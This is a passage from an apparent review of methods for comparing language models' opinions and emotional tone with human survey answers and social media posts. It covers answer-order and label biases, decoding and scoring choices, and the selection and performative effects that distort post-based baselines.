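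This undermines one of the earlier findings about base models. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were closest to moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. In the Pew data, these groups have the most evenly spread answers within the categories of ideology, income and religion. People over 65 and the widowed, who scored low with every model, have the least evenly spread answers within age and marital status. These differences in spread are enough to explain the results without a theory about training data.

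The later lean towards liberals is harder to attribute to ordering and labelling biases, though Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that these could explain it too. Text-davinci-003's favoured options matched the most common liberal answers, which a preference for certain letters would be unlikely to produce. Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct also departed from the entropy pattern before the researchers averaged over answer orders. These three models had used the most computing power in training of any in that comparison.

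Many newer chatbots don't spread their answers evenly. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all twenty times on 77% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%. When a model gives one fixed answer, its closeness to a group may instead reflect people's answering style. Wightman and colleagues tested this with their midpoint model.

### Labels and wording

Changing the labels on the answer options can even reverse a model's apparent moral preferences. In the Moral Machine experiment, people judged whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto later gave language models similar dilemmas and compared their choices with people's. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the test on 50,000 dilemmas with Llama 2 7B Chat and got virtually the same results as Takemoto. When they changed the labels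 of the two outcomes from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model's preferences reversed almost entirely.

With the new labels, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. It still appeared to have moral preferences, even though it was picking (B) regardless of content, because Takemoto's program had distributed the characters' traits unevenly between the two cases. For example, if older people die more often in the second case, a model that habitually chooses the second case appears to prefer sparing the young. When Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas, several apparent preferences disappeared in some models.

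Researchers can avoid relying on the letter alone, but the alternatives also have problems. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of reading a model's answers to 206 World Values Survey questions. One uses the probability of the letter, another uses the probability of the whole answer, such as "A. Strongly agree", and the third collects ten written replies and counts the choices. The results of all three changed when the researchers changed the prompt style, reversed the options or replaced the letters with numbers. Scoring the whole answer was the most stable method, and larger models gave more stable results than smaller ones.

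Some models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different symbols, and Bloomz, an open multilingual model, gives more probability to the version with the space. Shen and colleagues found that reading the probability from the wrong version could change more than half of a model's final answers.

### From a Western neighbour to further than Iran

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, shows how far such choices can move one model. He put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four open models of seven to nine billion parameters. He rescaled the answers to each question to run from 0 to 1, then measured the distance between a model and a country as the mean squared difference between the model's answers and the national averages. On this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, Western countries are up to 0.024 apart,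 and the largest gap among the countries he studied is 0.069, between Germany and Iran.

He varied two things. The model either gave a number straight away or reasoned in writing first, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. It also chose its words in one of two ways. With greedy decoding, a model always takes the most probable next word, so it gives the same reply every time. With sampling, it draws each word at random according to the probabilities, so its replies vary. These are the distances between a Mistral model and Americans:

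| Prompt | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 |

With reasoning and sampling, the model was about as far from Americans as some Western countries are from each other. Switching to greedy decoding made it nearly three times as far from Americans as Germans are from Iranians, even though the model, the questions and the human answers were the same. Reasoning helped under sampling but hurt under greedy decoding, so neither setting has a fixed effect that a researcher could subtract afterwards.

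Greedy decoding gave the larger distance for all four models under both prompts, though sometimes by very little. Libovický attributes this to greedy decoding capturing only a narrow part of what a model would normally produce. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and the model answers yes in 60% of its sampled replies, so the two averages match. Under greedy decoding the model answers yes every time, so its average is 1 instead of 0.6, and the squared difference from the human average is 0.16.

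The choice of score also matters. When Llama 3 gave only numbers, switching from greedy decoding to sampling reduced its squared distance from Americans from 0.098 to 0.073. But the same switch increased its Kullback-Leibler divergence from them, which compares whole distributions instead of averages, from 1.71 to 2.99.

These were small models, but the problem also occurs in larger commercial ones. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They gave each model the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 Americans and asked it to predict each person's views on vaccines. They scored the predictions both person by person and as a distribution.

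When the researchers rewrote the prompt as a formal survey record, Claude's agreement with individuals about federal oversight of vaccine safety rose by 0.046 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But its predicted distribution moved 0.036 of a step further from the real one, while the other two models' distributions moved closer. The agreement score can rise when predictions become more varied, even if the errors don't shrink, as happened with Claude. The shifts are small and concern steered predictions on a single question, but a reader who saw only one of the scores would have judged the new prompt an improvement or a setback depending on which score it was.

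The models also differed in the direction of their errors. In the survey, 70% of respondents agreed that vaccines are safe, 4% disagreed and 26% chose the neutral option. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude predicted that 34% would disagree. All three models almost never predicted the neutral answer. Huang and Lee cite earlier research in which most people who chose a neutral answer had no opinion, and suggest that the models infer a position for people who have none.

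### Answers that fit together too neatly

The scores described so far treat each question separately, so they don't measure whether a model combines opinions as people do. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 30 support both policy X and policy Y, 30 support neither, 20 support only X and 20 support only Y. Half the group supports each policy, and the correlation between the two opinions is 0.2. If a model supports both policies in half its runs and neither in the other half, its correlation is 1. It would still get a perfect score on each question, even though 40 people in the group support just one policy and the model never does.

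Libovický tested for this with a measure he calls self-correlation distance. For every pair of questions, he calculated how strongly the answers correlated across human respondents, and did the same across repeated runs of a model. He combined the differences between the two sets of correlations into one number. Countries differ from each other by 0.64 to 0.95 on this measure. The Mistral model, in the set-up that brought its average answers so close to Americans', differed from them by 1.62. Its correlations were also much stronger overall than people's, at 2.80 compared with about 1.66.

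In that set-up, Llama 3 did worse than Mistral on average answers (0.059) but better on correlations (1.29). Across all models and settings, a smaller distance on averages tended to go with a larger distance on correlations. Libovický concludes that some models score well by producing typical cases, whose opinions are more rigidly linked than those of real people.

The design may account for some of that rigidity. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so its earlier answers stayed in its context and could have pushed it towards consistency. Human respondents also remember their earlier answers, but perhaps less completely. Libovický acknowledges that treating one run of a model as one respondent is an assumption.

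Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar failure with a different test. They had models fill in entire census questionnaires, then trained a program to tell these from real ones. The program was right more than 90% of the time for every model.

Scoring correlations can also change which method seems best for making a model represent a group. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods using the small model phi-3 and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. The first method told the model in the prompt which group to answer for. The second used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of phi-3 that other researchers had trained further on Reddit posts by members of each group. On single questions from the World Values Survey, OpinionGPT came closer to people than prompting did for eight of the ten groups.

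The researchers then examined which answers rise and fall together from group to group, and compared the pattern in the model's answers with the human pattern. A score of 1 means the patterns match perfectly. Prompting scored 0.158 and OpinionGPT scored 0.090, reversing their earlier order. When the researchers combined the questions into twelve topics, the gap widened, with prompting at 0.240 and OpinionGPT at −0.018.

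Both methods fell far short of the 0.999 that two random halves of the human data scored with each other, so prompting should not be called the winner. When Williams and colleagues measured the size of the errors in the question-level correlations, OpinionGPT was slightly ahead again, with a lower error of 0.638 compared with 0.679. The correlations also rest on the average answers of ten groups, so they do not show how opinions combine within individual people.

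### Checks before comparing baselines

The simplest precaution is to vary the order and labels of the answers and average the results, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. Shen and colleagues also recommend using several styles of prompt, because models sensitive to one kind of change were usually sensitive to the other. They warn that stability isn't enough, because a method that gave every option the same probability would be stable but useless. When they asked models to rate actions in everyday situations, the ratings correlated only weakly with the models' survey answers, with most correlations between 0.1 and 0.3.

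Libovický recommends letting models reason before answering and sampling at least 100 replies. His average-based distance stabilized at about that number, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence needed several hundred. Most earlier studies had used between one and ten. His preferred set-up resembles the way people use chatbots, which is a good reason to choose it. It also produced the best match for Mistral, but that shouldn't count in its favor, because a researcher who selects the prompt that best fits the human data has partly decided the result in advance. Huang and Lee make a similar point about their own best prompts, which they chose using the same respondents they then used for the comparison.

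Correlation scores need a floor and a ceiling, as scores for single questions do. Williams and colleagues shuffled the human data to find the floor and used the two random halves to find the ceiling. Small groups need extra care. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* gives an example in which one group might have 15 respondents and another 350. Redrawing the human answers at random many times shows how much a score depends on who happened to be in the sample.

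Researchers should report more than one score, including one for correlations if they claim that a model represents a population. They should also record when they queried the model. When Huang and Lee repeated their original prompt one to two months later, GPT-5.4-mini's answers on vaccine safety had moved closer to the human distribution, while Claude's had moved further away. If a researcher tests one baseline in spring and another in summer, the model may have changed in between. To isolate the effect of the human data, the researcher has to run both baselines together, with the same prompts and the same score.

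## What happens when models are compared with social media posts?

Survey respondents choose from prewritten answers, so the results cannot show how people talk about a subject among themselves. But chatbots mostly produce prose, and to find out whose prose it resembles, researchers need human writing to compare it with. Social media supplies more of that than any questionnaire could.

### Why use posts at all?

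People wrote these posts without being asked for their views. A survey respondent who has never thought about vaccine approval may still answer a question about it, while someone who posts about it cared enough to write something. Posts also appear within hours of an event, whereas pollsters need time to write questions, test them and find respondents. Because people use their own words, their posts can show changing and mixed feelings that, as He and colleagues argue, fixed questions may miss.

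*MindVote* (Mao, Tao and Wang, 2025) also criticizes survey-based tests of language models for concentrating on politics and public institutions. Entertainment makes up at least 70% of the traffic on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and Reddit's largest communities talk about games and technology. A model that matches people well on gun laws could still match them badly on most of what they discuss. Surveys also remove context, such as a community's habits or that week's news, which *MindVote* considers part of an opinion.

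In return, the researcher gives up control over who speaks, and has to rely on people who know that others are reading.

### From tweets to closeness scores

He and colleagues used two collections of American tweets. The first began as 270 million tweets about COVID-19, posted by 2.1 million users between January 2020 and December 2021. The researchers kept the 9 million original tweets that were about five disputed issues (the origins of the virus, lockdowns, masks, schooling and vaccines) and came from users whose politics they could estimate. The second collection has about 12 million tweets on abortion, posted by about a million users between January 2022 and January 2023. During that period, the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had protected a right to abortion.

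The researchers classified users as liberal or conservative by the news links they shared, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that scores outlets for political bias. This method leaves out people who never share news.

They then divided the issues into narrower topics, 26 for the pandemic and 24 for abortion, by gathering keywords from Wikipedia and having GPT-4 group them. They dropped topics with fewer than 1,000 tweets from either side. Liberals wrote most of the remaining tweets, including about 2 million on abortion rights and access, compared with 71,000 from conservatives. This imbalance doesn't skew the scores, because each side has its own average, but a single baseline of "Twitter users" would have been mostly liberal.

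Next, the researchers had 36 language models write tweets on the same topics, 2,000 per model and topic, using ten differently worded prompts. They asked instruction-tuned models, which companies had trained further to follow requests, for a tweet on the topic. They gave base models the opening words of a text that introduces a tweet, and the models continued it. Two classifiers then rated the human and machine-written tweets, one for emotions and the other for moral concerns, and the researchers averaged the closeness scores over the topics.

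### Further from both sides than the sides are from each other

Tweets by liberals and conservatives resembled each other more than almost any model's tweets resembled either group's. GPT-3.5, one of the most capable models in the comparison, did worse than the base models. The extra training that companies use to make models helpful and agreeable had evidently not brought the emotions in the models' tweets closer to those in people's tweets.

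On COVID-19, every model was closer to liberals than to conservatives, and the difference was statistically significant. On abortion, some models were slightly closer to liberals and others to conservatives, but the differences were not significant. The results for moral profiles were similar.

He and colleagues suspect that the training data explain the contrast, though they did not test this. COVID-19 was new, and much of the discussion took place on social media, where liberal views dominate, while Americans have argued about abortion for decades and in many other places.

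The researchers also steered the models by asking them to write as a liberal or as a conservative. Almost all the base models produced nearly the same emotions either way. On COVID-19, eight of the twelve instruction-tuned models moved closer to both the group they were imitating and the other group. All twelve remained closer to liberals even when writing as conservatives, and steering hardly changed the size of this lean. On abortion, steering had less effect. Nearly all the steered models were still further from both sides than the sides were from each other.

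### Less anger, more optimism

The emotion profiles account for much of this. On mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B Chat expressed far less anger and disgust than people did, and far more optimism. Their moral language also focused more on care and loyalty and less on harm and subversion. When asked for a conservative tweet, the models expressed less optimism and more negative emotion, which He and colleagues read as a sign that the models associate conservatives with negativity. This shift also made the tweets more like those of real liberals, whose tweets were also angrier than the models'.

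Cheerfulness alone could even produce the apparent lean towards liberals. Suppose liberals' tweets are 60% anger and 40% optimism, conservatives' are 70% and 30%, and a model's are 20% and 80%, whatever the subject. On the plain Jensen-Shannon score, where higher means closer, the two groups score 0.91 with each other, while the model scores 0.65 with liberals and 0.56 with conservatives. The model is further from both groups than they are from each other, and it seems to lean liberal although its tweets have no political content. If steering raised its anger to 40%, it would score 0.83 with liberals and 0.74 with conservatives, which is closer to both but with a lean of the same size. The researchers found this pattern on COVID-19.

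For this explanation to hold, liberals' tweets must have been slightly less negative than conservatives' on the pandemic and about equally negative on abortion. The second condition is plausible in the year when liberals saw *Roe v. Wade* overturned. A program that wrote cheerful tweets without any politics would be a good test of the explanation, much as the model that always chose the midpoint was for the European survey.

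### How good are the classifiers?

Both classifiers make many mistakes. The emotion classifier, SpanEmo, has an F1 score of 0.713 on a standard set of tweets. A perfect F1 score is 1, and both missed emotions and false alarms lower it. SpanEmo's average accuracy on a sample of the abortion tweets was above 0.9, but accuracy can be high even when a classifier is bad at detecting a rare emotion. If only 10% of tweets express disgust, a program that never detects disgust is right 90% of the time. The moral classifier scored 0.71 on a sample of the COVID-19 tweets.

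He and colleagues reply that the same classifier rates both people's posts and models' output, so its errors should matter less in the comparison. This works if the errors are the same for both, but they may not be. People on Twitter are often sarcastic, and a classifier that labels "great job, Governor" as praise will underestimate human anger. If models' output is sarcastic less often, the true emotional gap is wider than the measured one. The classifiers' scores also reflect confidence that an emotion is present rather than its intensity, so mild irritation and rage can receive similar ratings.

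The writing task also differed. People on Twitter were reacting to something, such as a new rule or a stranger's insult, while the models received only a topic. A person asked to write a tweet about mask mandates, with nothing to react to, might sound bland too.

### Do newer models sound more like people?

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, dealt with this difference by having nine open models reply to real posts while imitating particular users of X (formerly Twitter), Bluesky and Reddit's main politics forum. They then trained a classifier to tell human replies from machine replies. When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then gave the models samples of the user's writing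 and relevant earlier posts, and picked the most human-looking of 20 attempts. The classifier was still right 70% to 80% of the time.

Emotion was the most persistent difference. Toxicity remained one of the best clues, as did positive emotion on X and Bluesky and negative emotion on Reddit. Instruction-tuned models were easier to detect than base models, which is consistent with the poor result for GPT-3.5 on Twitter. A 70-billion-parameter model did no better than models a tenth of its size. The detection rate does not measure emotional distance, because the classifier could use any clue, and after all the adjustments the most useful one was average word length.

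Other studies find the same cheerfulness outside politics. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral wrote posts about disability, and words such as "grateful", "joy" and "proud" distinguished their posts from real Reddit posts. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that models' conversations were more positive than human chat records. The difference was smaller for two reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. One of them, OpenAI's o3, did not differ significantly from people on one of the two sets of chats.

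The finding that models are less angry than people applies to default answers and light steering, and can reverse when a model has a user's own posts to copy. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) had six models stand in for 1,186 real X users during the 2024 American presidential election. About 5% of the users' own replies were toxic, meaning rude enough to drive others out of a discussion. Models that knew only a user's political leaning rarely wrote toxic replies. Given the user's profile and 30 past tweets, Google's models wrote them more often than the users did. The models also overused partisan symbols. In Democratic tweets, for example, DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did. The models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

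Disagreement is also hard for models to reproduce. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025), GPT-4 imitated users of 2016 Reddit forums supporting Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. It wrote almost no comments against a forum's candidate, although 22.3% of the users in the Trump data had a history of opposing him.

*ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated discussions with 9,817 real Reddit threads on twelve measures, including politeness, disagreement and the mix of emotions. A simulator passed a measure if two statistical tests found no difference between its threads and real ones. Two existing simulators passed at most 17% of the measures, even when they ran on GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The paper's own method has a model study a real thread and plan every comment before writing, then combines the best parts of up to three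 drafts. It passed 58% to 100% of the measures with the same two models, depending on the subject, but only 17% to 42% with the older GPT-4o mini. Politeness and disagreement remained among the hardest to match.

Newer models can thus come close to human tone when a program guides them with real examples. A person chatting with a model gives it no such guidance, so these pass rates do not apply to default answers. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

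### Predicting polls on Reddit and Weibo

Mao and colleagues instead used polls that Reddit and Weibo users set up for one another. They collected 7,648 polls from 2019 to 2025 and removed advertisements, duplicates, toxic content, polls with 100 votes or fewer and polls whose options had no natural order. This left 1,959 polls. Their dataset, MindVote, has 3,918 items because it includes each poll in both its original language and a machine translation.

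Each poll comes with notes on its platform, topic and date. One from April 2025 drew 6,567 votes on how threatened people feel by AI replacing their jobs. According to its notes, 58% of Reddit's users are American, and layoffs linked to AI had made workers anxious. Given the notes, fifteen models predicted the share of votes for each option.

OpenAI's o3 did best, with an average closeness of 0.892 on a score based on the Wasserstein distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 0.001 behind. An even spread of votes scored 0.701, and a fresh sample of the voters scored 0.972, so the leading models covered about 70% of the gap between chance and the human limit. The ranking again depends on the choice of score. GPT-4o predicted the winning option in 71% of polls, compared with 58% for o3, but its average closeness was lower, at 0.880.

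Suh and colleagues had trained three of the fifteen models further on survey results. All three did worse on MindVote than general-purpose models of the same family and size:

| Model | General-purpose | Trained on surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.844 | 0.805 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.807 | 0.774 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.782 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that training on surveys, which lack any social setting, leaves models unable to handle the context of real online discussion. Their figures only partly support this. When they removed the notes, scores fell by 7.0% to 7.5% for the survey-trained models and by 5.2% to 6.6% for their general-purpose counterparts, so the survey-trained models had evidently been using the context.

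The comparison is also uneven because Suh and colleagues started from base models, while the general-purpose versions had been trained to follow instructions. The task required a model to follow a long prompt, reason step by step and answer in a strict machine-readable format, so the lack of instruction training could explain some of the drop. A fairer test would first give both versions the same instruction training.

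The prompt told each model to act as an expert on voting patterns, so MindVote measures knowledge of how these users vote, not whether a model shares their opinions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly predicted that Reddit users would find paid TikTok subscriptions worthwhile, but that error doesn't show whether Claude would recommend one to someone who asked. Western models did better on Reddit polls and Chinese models did better on Weibo polls, and translating the polls made little difference. This suggests that models have more knowledge of the online culture in their training data.

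To test for shared opinions, a researcher could give the models the same polls without the notes or the expert role, and compare their default answers with the votes. Voters would still be choosing among options that someone else wrote, a limit that posts don't have.

### Posts that AI helped to write

The case for using posts assumes that people wrote them. All of the pandemic tweets and most of the abortion tweets in He and colleagues predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers who collect posts today can be less sure that people wrote them. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generates more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn.

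They also ran an AI detector on nearly a million LinkedIn posts. Posts with more signs of AI attracted slightly more reactions and comments than other posts by the same person, so a baseline built from popular posts would tend to contain more AI text. Political posts may be less affected, because the people who used AI most wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for those who used it least.

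AI may have changed the tone of human posts as well. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments from Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, but toxicity and hostility fell, even among comments that appeared to be written by humans. The researchers cannot be certain which comments involved AI, and they found no clear link between AI use and other emotions. If they are right about hostility, the same model could look closer in tone to people in 2026 than to people in 2021.

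Even light editing by AI can change what a post appears to support. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve people's tweets on subjects such as feminism and climate change while preserving the meaning. Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted the tweets towards support on every subject except atheism, and the other models showed broadly similar patterns. Someone who accepts such an edit publishes a position slightly different from her own. A researcher who later uses her post as human data then faces the same problem as with survey answers written by AI.

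## Who posts online, and do their posts show what they feel?

Even if a researcher could remove every post that AI helped write, the remaining posts would not show what Americans feel about masks or abortion, because most Americans have never tweeted about either. Four filters lie between a population and a set of posts. Some people never join the platform. Some members post constantly, and others occasionally or never. Those who post choose what to say in front of an audience. A ranking algorithm then decides which posts each user sees and in what order, so some posts reach thousands of people and others reach almost nobody.

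Who joins a platform and who posts on it both produce selection effects, meaning that the people in the data differ from the population. And people who do post don't always write what they feel. Researchers can adjust for selection effects by giving some people's posts more weight than others, but they can't fix the second problem this way, because weighting doesn't change what people wrote.

### Who joins

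Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) compared 2,791 American Twitter users with the adult population. At the time, 22% of adults used the site.

| | Twitter users | All US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 40 | 47 |
| At least a bachelor's degree | 42% | 31% |
| Household income above $75,000 | 41% | 32% |
| Democrats, or leaning that way | 60% | 52% |
| Very conservative | 14% | 25% |

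Similar shares of Twitter users and all adults called themselves very liberal, so the political gap arose mostly because fewer users were conservative. Users' opinions differed from the public's by several points on some questions. For example, 66% of users said immigrants strengthen the country, compared with 57% of all adults. Commercial models' survey answers most resemble those of educated and well-off people. Twitter users over-represent these people, so using all users as the baseline could make a model's positions look closer to the public's than a survey would.

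The membership has changed since then. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that 21% of adults used X in 2025 and 10% used it daily. Men were more than twice as likely as women to use it daily. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans had used the site, counting people who lean towards each party. By 2025, 19% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans had.

Other platforms also overrepresent some groups. About 40% of college graduates used Reddit, compared with 15% of people with no education beyond high school. Researchers would need a different correction for Reddit than for X, and a different one for X today than for Twitter in 2021.

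### Who posts, and how often

Most members of a platform write very little. In Pew's 2019 study, the median user tweeted twice a month, while the most active 10%, who tweeted a median of 138 times a month, wrote 80% of all tweets. Pew Research Center's *How U.S. adults on Twitter use the site in the Elon Musk era* (2023) reports that after Musk bought the site in October 2022, 20% of users wrote 98% of tweets. Because the two studies use different cut-offs, they don't show whether posting became more concentrated.

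An average over posts therefore describes mainly the heavy posters. Suppose 10% of users write 80% of the posts, and 70% of their posts are angry, compared with 20% of everyone else's. The share of all posts that are angry is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

Now count people equally, by taking the angry share of each user's own posts and averaging over users:

0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25%

Both figures are correct. A post picked at random has a 60% chance of being angry. If a user is picked at random first, and then one of that user's posts, the chance is 25%. A model whose tweets are angry 30% of the time would be 30 percentage points from the first baseline and only 5 from the second. He and colleagues averaged over posts, so their emotion profiles describe tweets by liberals and conservatives better than they describe a typical liberal or conservative user.

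How much this matters depends on how far heavy posters differ from everyone else. They differ little in their political positions. Pew Research Center found that 61% of the heaviest tweeters and 60% of other users were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and that 64% of both groups thought society treats black people less fairly than white people. The heaviest tweeters were somewhat more likely to say that immigrants strengthen the country (70% versus 65%).

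The heaviest tweeters and other users differ more in how much they care about politics and how much unpleasantness they accept. In the same study, 42% of the heaviest tweeters had tweeted about politics in the past 30 days, compared with 13% of the others. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* (2021) found that the most active users were also less likely to see the site's tone or civility as a major problem.

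Törnberg (2026), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, found a similar pattern in the American National Election Studies, which ask people to rate how warmly they feel toward each party from 0 to 100. People with a wide gap between their two ratings posted about politics more often than people with a narrow gap, on both Facebook and Twitter. Heavy posting may therefore distort a baseline for affect more than one for positions. This is only an inference, because neither Pew nor Törnberg measured how angry the posts were.

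On Twitter, the party balance among posters has changed much more than the balance among users. Törnberg estimated that in 2020 Democratic voters' share of posts was about 56 percentage points larger than Republican voters' share. By 2024 the balance had shifted about 73 points toward Republicans, giving them a modest majority of posts, although slightly more users still voted Democratic. Many Democrats kept visiting but posted far less, and the total volume of posts fell by nearly half.

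These estimates depend on how often respondents said they posted. Törnberg gave people who post several times a day a weight of 20 and people who post least often a weight of 2, a tenfold difference. Real differences are larger, since Pew's heavy tweeters wrote about 70 times as many tweets as the median user among the rest. A few very prolific accounts could therefore shift the true balance in either direction. But Törnberg used the same weights in both years, so the weights alone are unlikely to have produced a 73-point swing.

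The pandemic tweets that He and colleagues studied date from the years when Democrats wrote most of the posts on Twitter. Scoring liberals and conservatives separately doesn't make the conservatives who posted representative of conservatives in general. Those willing to argue on a mostly Democratic site may have been unusually combative or unusually moderate.

The site's appeal has also changed. In a later Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Republicans who post about politics on X said a major reason they do so is that their views feel welcome there, compared with 33% of Democrats who post about politics on X. If someone repeated the Twitter study today and found models closer to conservatives, the cause might be that different conservatives now post.

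### Writing for an audience

Performative expression is public expression that people shape for an audience, and it may differ from what they feel or believe. A baseline of public posts also leaves out private conversation, which is more common. Shearer (2026), in *How Do Americans Engage With News Online?*, reports that 56% of American adults had chatted about news or shared it privately online in the past week, while 26% had posted, shared or commented on it publicly. These figures don't measure whether people are gentler in private.

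Pew Research Center found that only 15% of Americans' tweets in the months after Musk bought Twitter were original. Another 40% were replies, 35% were retweets, and 9% quoted another tweet with a comment. Republicans mostly replied, while half of Democrats' tweets were retweets. He et al. kept only original tweets. If habits were similar in 2020 and 2021, they left out replies, which were the most common kind of tweet among Republicans and the kind in which users argue directly with each other.

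Audiences also reward some kinds of post more than others. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), by the psychologist William Brady and colleagues, analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users who received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again later. Infuriating news might have increased both the likes and the later outrage, so the researchers also ran experiments in a simulated Twitter where they controlled the rewards. Participants again expressed more outrage when it earned approval. Popular Science's *Social media really is making us more morally outraged* reports that the users who learned to express more outrage over time were mostly political moderates.

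Someone who learns that outrage earns likes may come to feel more of it, or may only express more of it, and posts alone can't show which. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues contacted Twitter users soon after they had posted, asked how outraged they were, and had other people judge the same tweets. The readers tended to infer more outrage than the users reported.

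Readers who spent more time on social media to learn about politics overestimated individuals' outrage more. In further experiments, Brady and colleagues found that such overestimates led people to overestimate the whole group's outrage, and to believe that the two political sides were more extreme and disliked each other more.

The gap could arise because authors exaggerate their outrage or because readers misjudge it. Brady said in an article on Nordot, a news platform, that exaggeration did not seem to explain all of the gap, but that the study was not designed to separate the two causes. In either case, a human baseline based on the outrage readers see in a set of tweets would overestimate the outrage the tweets' authors would report.

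Emotion classifiers can inherit this error because researchers usually train them on readers' labels. A classifier's anger score is then closer to a prediction of how much anger a reader would see in a post than to a measurement of how much its author felt. The score is the right measure for deciding whether a model sounds like people on Twitter, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model shares people's feelings.

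*Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (Robertson, Del Rosario and Van Bavel, 2024), a review of research on social norms, argues that such errors add up. A few people with extreme views post a great deal while moderates stay quiet, so readers conclude that extreme views are common. The result is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold one view and wrongly believe that most others hold a different one. A researcher who treats the average post as the average person's view makes the same mistake, even with more data.

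### Readers see different values in the same post

Readers disagree about the values in posts even more than their disagreements over politics might suggest. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), 281 American X users installed a browser extension that saved the posts in their feeds. Another 1,079 people then each rated 30 of these posts, covering 5,211 in total, for 19 values from the theory of Shalom Schwartz, whose questionnaire supplied some of the European Social Survey's questions. The raters first completed a short training course and passed a test.

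One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Every rater saw concern for others in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed widely about whether it expressed humility.

The researchers measured agreement by correlating two people's rankings of the 19 values in the same post. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average between people was 0.201. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with people slightly less, at 0.165, but reached 0.294 after further training on ratings that people had largely agreed on. On average, the retrained model therefore agreed with a person more than another person did.

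The low correlations exaggerate the disagreement. If two raters each see one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is slightly negative, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If neither sees any value, the calculation leaves the pair out, even though they agree completely. Epstein and colleagues therefore treat the correlations as useful for comparing raters and models, but not as a measure of agreement.

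Some of the disagreement comes from differences among the raters. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. Republicans were more likely than other raters to see six values, among them humility and care for nature. A researcher who uses posts as a baseline for values is therefore choosing raters as well as writers, and could get a different human distribution from the same posts by hiring different raters. Nobody asked the writers what they valued, so we can't tell from these ratings which raters were right.

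Some researchers have a language model label the posts instead of hiring readers. If they then compare those labels with the values in another model's writing, the human baseline already depends on how the first model labels people's values.

### What ranking makes visible

Social media companies mostly rank posts by how likely a user is to click, share or like them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) argue that this favours some values, especially enjoyment and novelty, over others. They built controls that let people on X say which of Schwartz's values they wanted to see more or less of, and reordered each person's feed to match.

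Across 188 reordered feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to the platform's. The researchers compared the two with Kendall's tau, which checks whether both rankings put the same post higher in each pair. Tau ranges from −1, when they disagree on every pair, to 1, when they agree on every pair. The average was 0.06, which means that, leaving ties aside, the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

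This is evidence that the platform's order has little relation to what users would choose, but not that the platform works against their values. Shuffling a feed at random would also give a tau near 0, and so would mistakes by the language model that labelled the posts. The experiment could only reorder posts the platform had already selected for each feed, so it can't show which posts the platform left out.

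Whether ranking affects a human baseline depends on how the researcher collects the posts. Collecting every public post that contains a keyword captures the ignored ones along with the popular ones, while sampling from people's feeds, or taking only posts with many likes, captures what the algorithm promoted. Epstein and colleagues drew 39% of their posts from the page where X recommends content and the rest from accounts that users follow. This suited their purpose, which was to learn what readers perceive, but it would be a poor sample of what Americans write.

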